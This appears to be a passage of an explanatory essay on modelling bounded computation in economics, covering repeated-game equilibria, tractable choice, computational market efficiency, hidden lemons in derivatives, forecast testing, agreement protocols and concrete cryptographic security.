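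Restricting players to polynomial time does not by itself bring cooperation to the finitely repeated game. Suppose two polynomial-time programs were in equilibrium and sometimes cooperated. Let t be the last round in which either ever cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could add a counter to her program and defect from round t on. She gains a point whenever the original program would have cooperated in round t, and she loses nothing later because the other player was going to defect anyway. The counter adds few steps, so the new program also runs in polynomial time, and the original pair was not in equilibrium.

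Cooperation does return if we require only an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than some small ε per round. Two unforgiving players can each gain at most 1 point by defecting in the last round, or 1/n per round on average. This also holds for players with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on the time limit.

Limits on the length of programs lie somewhere between these cases. Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, studied players that are Turing machines. According to *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines*, they showed that players can approximately sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the machines' size is limited and a certain hypothesis holds. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* also reports Lacote's later theorem that players in finitely repeated games can sustain cooperation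 exactly when one player's strategy has a description much shorter than the number of rounds. However, a short program may run for a very long time, so these are not limits on time either.

### Finding an equilibrium of a repeated game

Polynomial time matters more in games without a last round, where the players discount later payoffs slightly. Cooperation is easy to sustain in such games. Under a group of results known as the folk theorem, almost any division of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least her minmax payoff, the most she can secure when all the others try to minimize her payoff. The players follow an agreed schedule of moves, and if anyone departs from it, the others hold her to her minmax payoff forever.

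In 2005, Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one of these many equilibria when there are two players. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that the task is probably intractable for three or more players, despite the abundance of equilibria.

They first proved that it can be NP-hard to work out how to punish someone. In their game, two punishers each name a vertex of a graph and one of three colours for it. The third player picks one punisher and wins if she guesses the vertex that punisher named. She also wins if the punishers gave the same vertex different colours or neighbouring vertices the same colour. If the graph's n vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, the punishers can hold her chance of winning to 1/n. If not, she can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n^2). For ten vertices,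 these chances are 10% and about 10.3%. Calculating her minmax payoff, the lowest chance of winning the punishers can hold her to, precisely enough to distinguish the two cases would show whether the graph has such a colouring, which is an NP-complete problem.

The players might still find an equilibrium without computing these punishments. To rule this out, Borgs and colleagues add a "kibitzer" to an ordinary game for two players. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the players and an alternative move. That player pays the kibitzer whatever she would have gained by making the alternative move, or collects from him what she would have lost. These payments replace the original payoffs.

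Suppose the original game is matching pennies, and the player who wants the coins to match shows heads 60% of the time while the other tosses a fair coin. The other player could earn 0.2 points per round by always showing tails, so the kibitzer names that player and the action tails, and earns 0.2 per round himself. He earns nothing only if both players toss fair coins, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. In any original game, likewise, he earns nothing only if the two players play a Nash equilibrium. Every player in the new game, including the kibitzer, can guarantee an average of at least zero, and the payments always sum to zero, so in any equilibrium of the repeated game each player averages exactly zero. The two players must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every round.

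An algorithm that finds equilibria of repeated three-player games would thus find equilibria of all two-player games played once. Finding equilibria of these two-player games is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have solutions, as Brouwer's theorem guarantees for stable prices, but nobody knows a general polynomial-time method for finding them. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, even when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1.

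### Punishment by encrypted message

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but reject the conclusion that equilibria are hard to find. They argue that if we care about finding equilibria efficiently, we presumably have players with limited computing power in mind, so we should also limit how those players can deviate. They require a strategy to withstand only deviations that a polynomial-time machine could carry out. They also let the players toss coins and remember the results. Assuming secure public-key encryption exists, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds approximate equilibria for any fixed number of players.

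Encryption helps because punishers do better when they can coordinate secretly. Suppose each of two punishers shows heads or tails, and the person they are punishing names a side. She wins if the two coins differ or if both show the side she named. If the punishers toss separate coins, she wins with probability 3/4, the lowest they can achieve by choosing independently. If they share a single secret toss and both show its result, she wins only half the time, though she would always win if she knew the result.

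The players have no private channel, so they need to agree on a secret while the player they are punishing watches. In the strategy of Halpern and colleagues, everyone starts by following a fixed schedule of moves. If player j departs from it, each of the others creates a pair of keys and announces the public one, which anyone can use to encrypt messages. They spell out the public keys in their moves, with some moves standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One punisher then picks a random seed, encrypts it separately for each of the other punishers, and spells out the results in the same way. Player j sees every move but has no secret key to decrypt the seed.

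From then on, the punishers feed the seed and the round number into a pseudorandom function and use each output to pick a joint move. The outputs look random to any polynomial-time observer without the seed. If player j could do noticeably better against these joint moves than against truly random ones, her strategy would break either the encryption or the pseudorandom function.

In the kibitzer's game, this removes the need to find a Nash equilibrium. The players can punish him by drawing their joint moves from a correlated equilibrium of the original game. This is a random plan that no player has a reason to depart from after learning her own part, as when a traffic light shows one driver red and the other green. If the kibitzer cannot predict the draw, no alternative move he names earns him anything on average. Correlated equilibria are much easier to find than Nash equilibria because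 linear programming can compute them.

Avoiding the hardness result requires both changes to the model. If the players had no memory, their moves would depend only on the public history. The kibitzer could run their programs on that history in polynomial time and find the best alternative move, so the hardness proof would still work. If the kibitzer had unlimited time, he could find the seed by trying every possibility.

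The punishment takes a long time to organise. With keys and encrypted messages of 2,048 bits, and one bit per move, two punishers need about 4,096 rounds before they can begin. At one round a day, that would take more than eleven years, during which player j could do as she likes. The theorem therefore applies only to players so patient that thousands of rounds have little effect on how they value the whole game.

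Punishing may also hurt the punishers, so the threat may not be credible. Halpern and colleagues give another strategy that remains an approximate equilibrium after any history of play. It ends the punishment after a limited number of rounds, and the players stop using each key before anyone could gain much by knowing it. They need to do this because, once a public key is known, some short program contains the matching secret key. The definition of equilibrium counts that program as an available deviation, even if nobody can find it.

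Another reason to use approximate equilibria is that there may be no best reply within polynomial time. As Halpern and colleagues point out, any polynomial-time machine may do slightly worse than another that runs a little longer. Players without a time limit can face a similar problem. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, show that in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

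### One game has no growth rate

Polynomial time describes how running time grows with input size, so the term has no meaning for a strategy in a single game of fixed size. Halpern and colleagues therefore define equilibrium for an infinite sequence of games, G_1, G_2, G_3 and so on, where G_k has size k. A sequence of strategies is an approximate equilibrium if, for every polynomial-time deviation, there is some k_0 such that the deviation gains at most ε(k) in G_k for all k ≥ k_0. The margin ε(k) may shrink as the games grow.

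Like the criterion for logical inductors, this definition ignores any finite number of early cases, so the strategies for the first million games could be absurd. k_0 can also differ between deviations, so for any particular game some deviation may still work, even though each one eventually fails.

A polynomial-time player with a limit of n^11 steps, for example, has enough time to factor any 2,048-bit RSA key. If the punishers use RSA encryption, she can read their seed in every game with keys no longer than that. The theorem implies only that her method will stop working in larger games.

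In the strategy as written, the size of the game also sets the strength of the encryption. In a game with ten moves per player, the punishers would use encryption with a security parameter of 10, which anyone could break. The game allows longer keys, and real players would choose them. But to be confident in those keys, they would need an estimate of how many steps it takes to break them, compared with how many their opponent can perform. The asymptotic theorem shows that the method is sound in principle but doesn't provide that estimate.

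The hardness result has the same limitation. Borgs and colleagues' theorem is about algorithms that must work for games of every size. It doesn't imply that any particular three-player game is hard, and a computer can find an equilibrium quickly when each player has only two or three moves.

### Choosing many things at once

Polynomial time can also restrict the choices of a single person. Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022) adds a tractability axiom to expected utility theory. The axiom requires that some algorithm can take a description of any menu and determine what the person chooses, in time polynomial in the length of the description. It excludes only patterns of choice that no efficient algorithm could produce, whereas some other models lower the person's utility as computing time increases.

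The axiom has strong consequences when one choice consists of many smaller ones. Suppose a woman needs at least $1 to pay a bill and cares about nothing else. She has two investments to make and can choose option A or option B for each. One of three equally likely events will happen. Option A pays $1 in the first two events, and option B pays $1 in the third. For a single investment, A is twice as likely to pay. But if she chooses A for both, she can pay her bill only two times in three, while choosing one of each ensures that she can pay it.

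She has only four combinations to consider with two investments but more than a billion with 30, although the menu still has a short description. In general, her problem is as hard as finding an assignment that satisfies the most clauses of a logical formula. Each investment corresponds to a variable, its options to "true" and "false", and each event to a clause. An option pays $1 in each event whose clause it satisfies, so she gets at least $1 in an event exactly when at least one condition in its clause holds. Maximizing the number of satisfied clauses is NP-hard even when each clause has only two conditions.

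Camara proves that this difficulty is typical. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility and doesn't care which of the smaller decisions an outcome comes from. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, her choices can be tractable only if her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. She can then make each decision without considering the others, which psychologists call narrow choice bracketing. If she cares only about her total income, for example, the result implies that her utility must be linear in it, so she cannot be averse to risk.

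Decisions that play different roles can interact to some extent. Suppose 30 decisions form a chain, and each affects the value only of the next. An agent can go through them in order, keeping the best plan so far for each option of the latest decision. With two options each, this takes about 120 comparisons instead of a billion. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing. His general theorem limits how densely the decisions can interact, measured by the size of the largest complete graph that the network of interactions contains as a minor.

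Camara's results explain why someone with limited time might bracket her choices, but they don't show that she should. Suppose the woman with the bill has ten investments. For every investment, option A pays $1 in the same event, which has a probability of 10%. Option B pays $1 in a different event for each investment, and each of those events has a probability of 9%. No two of these eleven events can occur together. If she brackets, she chooses A ten times and can pay the bill with a probability of 10%. If she instead goes through the investments one at a time and considers what each option adds to her earlier choices, she chooses A once and B nine times, which raises the probability to 91%. Fast procedures like this one can violate the axioms of expected utility across menus. Camara shows that someone with an intractable goal can do better by giving up those axioms than by following them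 tractably.

It is less clear whether the theory explains the bracketing that psychologists observe. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. Of those asked, 73% chose both a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. There were only four combinations to compare, so intractability cannot be the direct reason. People may have been using a habit that suits larger problems, but that is a psychological hypothesis that the theorem doesn't support.

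### Why shopping data cannot reveal tractability

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2011). They proved that if a consumer's purchases are consistent with maximizing any utility function, they are also consistent with maximizing one for which a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best affordable bundle at all prices. An economist therefore could never conclude from her purchases alone that her utility function is hard to maximize.

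Purchases can refute utility maximization itself. Suppose a consumer buys 4 apples and 1 pear when apples cost $2 and pears $1, for $9 in total. She could have bought 1 apple and 4 pears for $6, so she seems to prefer the first bundle. If the prices are then swapped and she buys 1 apple and 4 pears for $9, when the first bundle would cost $6, she seems to prefer the second. No utility function on which more is better fits both purchases. By the theorem, data that contain no contradiction of this kind, and no longer cycle of preferences, can never count against tractability.

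For goods that one can divide into any amounts, a theorem of Sydney Afriat's from 1967 shows why. Let x_t be the bundle bought on occasion t at prices p_t. If the data contain no contradiction, there are numbers U_t and positive numbers λ_t such that the purchases maximize

u(x) = the smallest of the values U_t + λ_t · p_t · (x − x_t),

where p_t · (x − x_t) is how much more x would have cost than x_t on that occasion. Each of these values is linear in x, so finding the best affordable bundle is a linear program. The result is more surprising for goods sold only in whole units, which Echenique and colleagues also cover. For these, even maximizing a simple sum of values within a budget is NP-hard.

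Camara asks which utility functions a person can maximize over every menu in a rich class, including menus whose events encode logical formulas. Echenique and colleagues instead ask which utility functions fit a finite list of purchases, and they can choose the function after seeing the list. The consumer's real utility function may be intractable, but a tractable one will agree with it on everything she has bought. Her budgets are also simple, with one price for each good, so the consumer never faces the kind of correlated lotteries that make the woman's investments hard to choose.

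An economist could observe something closer to Camara's menus by offering people several lotteries at once. If the woman with two investments chooses one A and one B, she isn't bracketing, provided she prefers $1 to nothing. This would count against tractable expected utility if one symmetric utility function described her choices for any number of investments. But with two investments she can easily compare all four combinations, and she may bracket when there are fifty. Her choices would then be tractable at every size, but they would violate the assumption that a single utility function describes them all.

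## Markets and forecasters judged by limited computation

Financial economists call a market efficient if its prices reflect all available information, so that nobody can use that information to make money. This definition ignores the computation needed to use the information, much as the standard definition of a strategy ignores the computation needed for factoring. In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009) propose calling a market efficient relative to a budget of time, memory or some other resource if no strategy within that budget makes a profit. The criterion for logical inductors sets a similar condition for traders limited to polynomial time.

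### A budget of memory

Hasanhodzic and colleagues mainly study memory. In their model, the daily price changes of a single good follow a repeating pattern. A strategy with memory m uses only the last m changes to decide each day whether to bet on a rise, bet on a fall, or not bet. Its gain over one repetition of the pattern is the number of winning bets minus the number of losing bets, regardless of the size of the price changes.

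Suppose the daily changes are −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2, repeating every week. When a trader with a memory of two days sees −1 followed by 1, the next change is a fall two times in three, so she bets on a fall. She is wrong only on the seventh day and gains 6 − 1 = 5 per week. A third or fourth day of memory doesn't help, because the four changes before the fall on day 5 are the same as the four before the rise on day 7. With a fifth day of memory, she can tell day 5 from day 7 and gains 7 per week.

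Other patterns give traders with short memories no expected profit. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether the price rises or falls by 1 on each of three days, and the change on the fourth day is the product of those three changes. The pattern then starts again with new tosses. Each change is independent of the two before it, so a trader who remembers only two days can't predict it better than chance. A trader who remembers three days can bet every day that the next change will equal the product of the last three. She always wins on the fourth day and breaks even on average on the others, for an expected gain of 1 every four days.

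For every m, the same construction gives a market that is efficient for traders who remember m days but not for traders who remember m + 1. Whether prices are efficient therefore depends on how much memory we assume traders have. The result does not involve polynomial time, since one extra day of memory is enough and multiplying a few signs takes hardly any time.

Trading by people with small computational budgets can also create profits for people with larger ones. In one of the paper's examples, the price pattern has two halves, each with a large change of 30 and a small change at the end. The same evidence comes before both small changes, but they go in opposite directions, so the evidence doesn't help predict them. A trader with a long memory can predict both large changes and gains 2. A trader with a short memory can predict only the large change in the first half, and her trading reduces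 it to 29. The halves now look different, so a trader with a long memory who arrives later can predict the small changes too, and gains 4. If another trader with a long memory had come first, both large changes would have shrunk to 29 and the halves would still look alike.

The definition depends only on whether a profitable strategy exists within the budget, not on whether anyone could find it. If the product depends on 21 coin tosses instead of three, the winning rule is just as simple to state. But there are about two million possible sequences of 21 rises and falls, so someone trying to learn the rule by recording what follows each sequence would see any particular sequence about once in 5,700 years of daily prices.

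### Are markets efficient only if P = NP?

The difficulty of finding strategies is the subject of Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*. He considers weak-form efficiency, which requires only that nobody can profit by analysing past prices. A strategy in his sense looks at the last t price changes, each up or down, and decides whether to hold the asset or stay out of the market. It takes a single pass through the price record to check what a given strategy would have earned. But a strategy needs a decision for each of the 2^t possible sequences, so there are 2^(2^t) strategies. (Maymin gives the number as 2^(t+1), which is too low.)

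Maymin shows that an investor trading a single asset doesn't have to search through the possible strategies. She can add up the price changes that followed each sequence and hold the asset after those with a positive total. The problem becomes hard when she has many assets to choose from and a limited budget. Each asset then has a price and an expected profit after each sequence, and she wants the most profitable selection she can afford. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. Maymin also assumes that investors test longer sequences as the price record grows, so that the sequence length, t, is a fixed fraction of the number of prices, n. He concludes that if P = NP, investors will find every pattern quickly and trade it away, and that if P ≠ NP, there will eventually be too many possibilities for them to check and the market will be inefficient.

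The last step doesn't follow. If every price change is an independent coin toss, no strategy makes money on average, and the market is efficient whether or not P = NP. NP-completeness concerns the hardest possible collections of assets and prices. To show that a market is inefficient, we would need evidence that its actual prices contain a profitable pattern and that investors cannot find it.

The knapsack problem is also easier than its NP-completeness suggests. It is NP-complete only because complexity theorists measure the budget by its number of digits. With 1,000 items and a budget of $1 million in whole cents, a standard method finds the best selection in about 10^11 steps, which takes a computer a few minutes. Other methods run in polynomial time and give up at most 1% of the best possible profit. Maymin thinks approximation matters little in finance, because knowing that 99% of strategies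 fail still leaves the valuable ones to find. That reason doesn't apply to these methods, because their 1% error is a share of the investor's profit rather than a share of the strategies.

The assumption that t grows with n causes a different problem. Suppose investors have 2,000 daily prices and test 100-day sequences. There are 2^100 possible sequences but only about 1,900 in the record, so almost certainly no two are the same. The best strategy holds the asset after every sequence that happened to precede a rise. It has a perfect record but gives no guidance about tomorrow, because tomorrow's sequence will also be new. Maymin rejects an earlier version of his own argument for a similar reason, since it allowed a strategy that bought on exactly the days when the market went up.

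For the other direction, he describes how an efficient market could solve the satisfiability problem. Each variable becomes a security, with "true" as an order to buy it and "false" as an order to sell. Each clause becomes a set of three orders, and filling one cancels the other two. For "a or b or not c", the customer asks to buy A, buy B or sell C. Exchanges do not offer such orders across different securities, though they could. A more serious problem is that the market could fill "buy B" for one clause and "sell B" for another, which would make b both true and false. The market could therefore fill an order from every set even when no assignment satisfies the formula.

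Maymin considers the possibility that P = NP with an enormous exponent, and argues that investors would eventually catch up with any polynomial because computing power grows exponentially. But with 10,000 daily prices, an n^100 procedure takes 10^400 steps, far more than Lloyd's estimate for the whole history of the universe. If computing power could grow exponentially forever, investors might also keep up even if P ≠ NP, which would put the other half of Maymin's claim in doubt. A search that takes 2^(n/20) steps on n monthly prices doubles in length every 20 months, and computers have improved at about that rate for long periods.

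Maymin gives the example of a momentum strategy, which buys stocks that have recently risen and sells those that have fallen. It returned −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the standard database of US stocks grew from about 125,000 monthly entries to 1.75 million. This fits his prediction that more data leave more patterns undiscovered, but much else changed over those 60 years, and three periods are too few to isolate the effect of the amount of data.

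Under Hasanhodzic and colleagues' definition, by contrast, harder patterns make a market more efficient for traders with limited computation, because they can't profit from patterns they can't find. Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, concludes that this kind of efficiency is the norm. His evidence includes a proof that processing the systems brokers use to route orders is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. This is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that prices are hard to predict on an ordinary day.

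Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, deals with worst cases more carefully. He argues that firms can keep prices high together only if they can detect a firm that secretly departs from the agreement, and that detecting it is NP-hard. His conclusion also assumes that no polynomial-time method does noticeably better than guessing on the cases that actually arise, which he acknowledges is "strictly stronger" than P ≠ NP. He also allows that collusion can survive if firms detect cheating somewhat more than half the time. The proof that detection is NP-hard has a further problem. In the market it constructs, every firm is supposed to charge the same fixed price and all prices are public, so anyone could see a price cut immediately. Firms don't need to solve the hard problem, which is working out which state of demand explains the sales.

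### Bad assets hidden in derivatives

A seller of derivatives may have a reason to make them hard to analyse, though nobody arranges stock prices that way. A derivative is a contract whose payoff depends on other assets. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pools, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Pooling is supposed to protect buyers from a seller who knows more than they do, because a few bad loans have little effect on a large pool. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows how a seller could undo this protection.

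In their model, the seller has many classes of assets, such as mortgages from different places. Some classes are lemons, in which every asset defaults. An asset in any other class pays with probability 1/2. The seller knows which classes are lemons, while buyers know only how many there might be. She creates many derivatives, each of which depends on assets from D different classes and pays a fixed sum unless too many of those assets default.

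Suppose each derivative depends on a pool of 400 assets and pays unless more than 230 default. Without lemons, about 200 default, give or take 10, and the derivative fails about 0.1% of the time. If 2% of all assets are lemons and the seller distributes them at random, the failure rate rises only to about 0.4%. But if the seller instead puts 80 lemons into each of a chosen tenth of the pools, about 240 assets in each of those pools will default, and the derivatives that depend on them will fail about 86% of the time. Replacing a fifth of a pool with lemons is enough to make its derivative likely to fail because random variation in the number of defaults is small compared with the size of the pool. In general, the number of lemons needed is proportional to the square root of the number of assets in the pool.

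Everyone can see which assets each derivative includes. A buyer can draw a graph with a vertex for each derivative, a vertex for each asset class, and an edge wherever a derivative includes an asset from a class. The seller's trap appears in this graph as a group of derivatives and a group of classes with unusually many edges between them. An honest random arrangement almost never contains such a trap. A buyer with unlimited time can check every group of classes for one, but with 1,000 classes, of which 20 may be lemons, there are about 3 × 10^41 groups to check.

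Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random graph from one with a hidden dense part, if that part is not too large or too dense. Telling them apart is the planted densest subgraph problem, which cryptographers have also proposed as a basis for encryption. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP because it requires typical cases to be hard. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* makes this point in reply to Mike Trick, who had observed that computers can often solve NP-hard problems. Arora and colleagues say they chose almost the strongest version of the assumption consistent with known algorithms, so better algorithms would reduce their estimates of the damage.

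The paper measures the damage as the fall in expected payoff when the number of lemon classes goes from zero to its maximum. If the seller sold the assets directly, this cost would be n, the average number of lemon classes. The table applies the paper's formulas to 4,000 classes and 1,000 derivatives with 400 assets each, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| What the seller offers | Cost with honest pools | Cost with a hidden trap |
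|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | n | n |
| Derivatives that pay a fixed sum or nothing | 0.2n | 2n |
| Ordinary CDOs, with the seller bearing the first losses | 0.01n | 0.1n |

A trap leaves buyers of fixed-sum derivatives worse off than if there were no derivatives. In ordinary CDOs, a trap multiplies the cost by ten, but buyers still do better than if they had bought the assets directly. The effect is much larger in CDOs built from other CDOs. When these have fixed payments, the cost is close to zero if they are built honestly, but a trap can destroy nearly the entire payoff.

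Buyers who suspect a trap will offer less, which hurts honest sellers. Arora and colleagues give an example in which the seller values a dollar of assets at only 90 cents because she needs cash. If she sells the assets directly, the need to convince buyers that her assets are good costs her 6.23% of the best possible total value. If she sells many derivatives instead, she loses 2.34% when buyers can rule out a trap and about 8.5% when they can't, though both figures rest on assumed ranges for the portfolio's value. If she sold nothing, she would lose 9%.

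These results are asymptotic, so the assumption implies nothing about a market of any particular size, such as the 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 asset classes in an example that Boing Boing (2009) relayed. Arora and colleagues say that most of the effects are already significant for sizes in the thousands. That looks too optimistic for CDOs built from CDOs. In their parameters for that case, a market with N asset classes has pools of N^0.3 assets, and a trapped pool of D assets contains 6√D lemons. With 1,000 classes, a pool would have about eight assets but would need to contain 17 lemons. Pools become large enough to hold the required lemons only at about 154,000 classes.

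The paper isn't evidence that sellers tampered with derivatives before the crisis. Arora and colleagues accept that faulty pricing models were probably to blame, and note that in some versions of their model, buyers couldn't prove tampering even after the losses. Buyers might protect themselves by insisting on a different design, since *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) shows that the problem disappears if sellers have to construct derivatives in a certain form.

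The seller doesn't need more computing power than the buyers, because she knows where she put the lemons. The argument uses polynomial time to define a buyer who can't find them. It would work just as well with any other limit, as long as the seller can plant the lemons easily and the buyer can't find them within that limit.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A buyer who can't check a portfolio may rely on an expert, but must then judge whether the expert knows anything. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, ask whether someone who forecast a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it rained. One popular answer is to judge many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 25% of the days for which she said 25%, and likewise for her other forecasts. This is a weak test, because someone who always says 50% is calibrated if it rains every other day. In 1998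 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated on any sequence of days, provided she randomises her forecasts.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes far beyond calibration. If a test based on a finite record of forecasts and outcomes almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then one who knows nothing about them can almost always pass it too. The argument treats the test as a game in which nature chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail. If she knew how nature randomised, she could forecast the true probabilities and would almost always pass. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some random choice of forecasting methods does equally well without this knowledge, whatever the weather turns out to be.

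The proof doesn't account for how long she would need to find these methods, and a single year of daily weather has 2^365 possible sequences of rainy and dry days. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) describe a linear-time test and a probability distribution for nature under which an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving computationally hard problems. In the earlier version of the paper, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) prove that these problems are PSPACE-hard. Their test requires the forecaster to act as the prover in an interactive proof, a procedure in which someone with little computing power questions a prover with much more until the answers convince him.

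Factoring gives a simple test of the same general kind. Suppose the weather on the first 2,048 days spells out a product of two primes in binary, with rain for 1 and no rain for 0, and the weather on the next 1,024 days spells out the smaller prime. The tester checks by division whether the second number is that prime. If it isn't, every forecaster passes. If it is, he multiplies together the probabilities the forecaster gave to the actual weather on those 1,024 days, and fails her if the result is below 1%.

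A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails at most 1% of the time, because a factor to which she correctly gives less than a 1% chance appears less than 1% of the time. An ignorant forecaster who always says 50% gives the factor a probability of only 2^(−1,024). To pass, the ignorant forecaster must give it at least 1%. If she does, someone could simulate the weather from her forecasts, one day at a time, and expect to find the factor within about 100 attempts, so her forecasting method could be used to factor large numbers.

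Real weather never encodes prime factors, so a fraud would pass this test in practice. Fortnow and Vohra's result is similarly limited because it concerns a specially chosen distribution. It shows that Sandroni's theorem depends on unlimited computation, but it doesn't provide a test that would expose an ignorant forecaster of ordinary weather. Computational limits don't help with calibration tests, because a forecaster with no knowledge can pass them using polynomial-time methods.

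The expert's computing power may be limited too. If nature picks new primes each time and the expert knows only how it picks them, she also has to factor the number, and she fails as the uninformed forecaster does. She passes if she knows the particular primes. We therefore need to define what it means to know nature's distribution. Chung, Lui and Pass study forecast testing cryptographically in *Can theories be tested?* They call a test complete if an informed forecaster passes with high probability, and sound if an uninformed one passes only with small probability. They introduce several versions of both requirements.

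These tests need a problem that is quick to check and slow to solve, so the gap between checking and solving matters more than the class of polynomial-time algorithms. For example, a forecaster with as much computing time as the 2020 factoring record took could pass the factoring test if it used an 829-bit number. Some remedies don't involve computation. In *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that tests can separate experts from non-experts if the expert can acquire more information and refine what she knows.

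### Agreement without exact Bayesian reasoning

Calibration is too weak to identify experts, but a stronger form of it can replace a much more demanding assumption about how people learn from each other. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same correct prior probabilities and update them perfectly, their estimates must be equal once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

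Later work turned this into conversations in which two agents exchange estimates until they agree. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) points out that these conversations still require both to compute exact probabilities from everything they know, which may be intractable. Someone who knows a product of two primes, for example, would have to be certain of every digit of the factors. One earlier method treats this calculation as a single step, but the number of such steps it needs grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the accuracy required.

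*Tractable Agreement Protocols* replaces perfect updating with calibration conditions that people can meet using efficient methods. Suppose two forecasters discuss the chance of rain every day. On some days he says 30% and she replies 60%. A suitable condition requires that it rain on about 60% of those days. Her average squared error on them is then 0.24 and his is 0.33, so her reply lowers the error by 0.09, the square of the difference between their forecasts. If he must meet the same condition when he answers her, each message that differs from the last by at least ten percentage points lowers the average squared error by at least 0.01. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so differences that large can't occur on every day for more than 100 messages.

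A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior automatically satisfies the condition, but someone with far less computing power can satisfy it too. In the factoring example, she can say 50% for a digit of the factor and be right half the time. Unlike the test for ignorant forecasters, this argument works even if no problem is hard, as long as the methods are fast enough for the two to use.

Two people can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose each sees a different coin toss, and it will rain if the coins match. Both put the chance of rain at 50%, so they agree at once, although together they know the answer. Unlimited computation wouldn't help them if they exchanged only these estimates. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) therefore studies when agreement also combines both sides' information, again using tractable conditions that Bayesian reasoners satisfy.

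## Other ways to model limited computation

Instead of using a polynomial-time cutoff, a theorist can model agents with limited computing power by giving them a specific number of steps, penalizing them for the steps they take, looking for the best program on a particular machine, or measuring running time in finer detail.

To compare these approaches, suppose an agent has a procedure that solves her problem in 2^k · n steps, where n is the length of the input and k measures some other feature of it. If n is 1,000 and k is 10, the procedure takes about a million steps, or a millisecond on a computer that performs 10^9 steps a second. If k is 100 instead, it takes about 1.3 × 10^33 steps, and a supercomputer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 million years.

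If k is the same for every input, 2^k is a constant and the procedure runs in linear time, so a polynomial cutoff allows it whether k is 10 or 100. If k can grow in proportion to n, the running time is exponential and the cutoff excludes the procedure, even if the agent only ever meets inputs with k = 10. To keep using it, she would have to add a time limit.

### A stated number of steps

Cryptographers once used a polynomial cutoff almost exclusively. They called an encryption scheme secure if every polynomial-time attacker's chance of breaking it fell faster than 1/n^c for every constant c, where n is the length of the key. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, argue that this approach settles only the most basic question. They compare it to caring only whether a problem is in P, when most research on algorithms concerns problems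 already known to be in P.

An encryption scheme's security can instead be measured explicitly. An attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length. A device that holds the secret key encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair, and the attacker has to work out which. Her advantage is the probability that she answers "right" when the device encrypts the right messages, minus the probability that she answers "right" when it encrypts the left ones. Someone who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and someone who always knows has an advantage of 1. The scheme's security is a function that gives the largest advantage an attacker can have within given limits on running time, number of messages and amount of text.

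Cipher block chaining, a popular way to encrypt long messages, shows why this is useful. It splits the message into blocks of l bits and mixes each block with the previous encrypted one before encrypting it. Bellare and colleagues prove that, even if the underlying cipher is perfect, an attacker who has seen B blocks can have an advantage of up to about B^2/2^l, and describe an attack that comes within a constant factor of this. With 64-bit blocks, the bound is about one in 17 million after 8 megabytes. After 34 gigabytes it reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything. Under an asymptotic definition, the block length grows with the key and the scheme counts as secure, but the user can't work out from this when to change her key.

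Cryptographers usually summarise such results in bits. A system has b bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^b operations. At 10^18 operations a second, breaking 80 bits would take two weeks. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) notes that 80 bits is no longer adequate under US government guidance, and that a 1,024-bit RSA key provides no more than that. The present minimum is 112 bits, which would take 165 million years to break at the same speed. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, discusses raising the minimum to 128 bits, and Archer (2024), in *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions*, dates the change to the end of 2030.

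These figures assume a particular kind of machine. For algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, NIST uses five broad categories, each defined by comparison with a standard attack, such as trying every key of a 128-bit cipher. According to Project Eleven's *NIST PQC Security Categories*, the categories avoid relying on exact bit counts, which are uncertain once quantum computers are possible.

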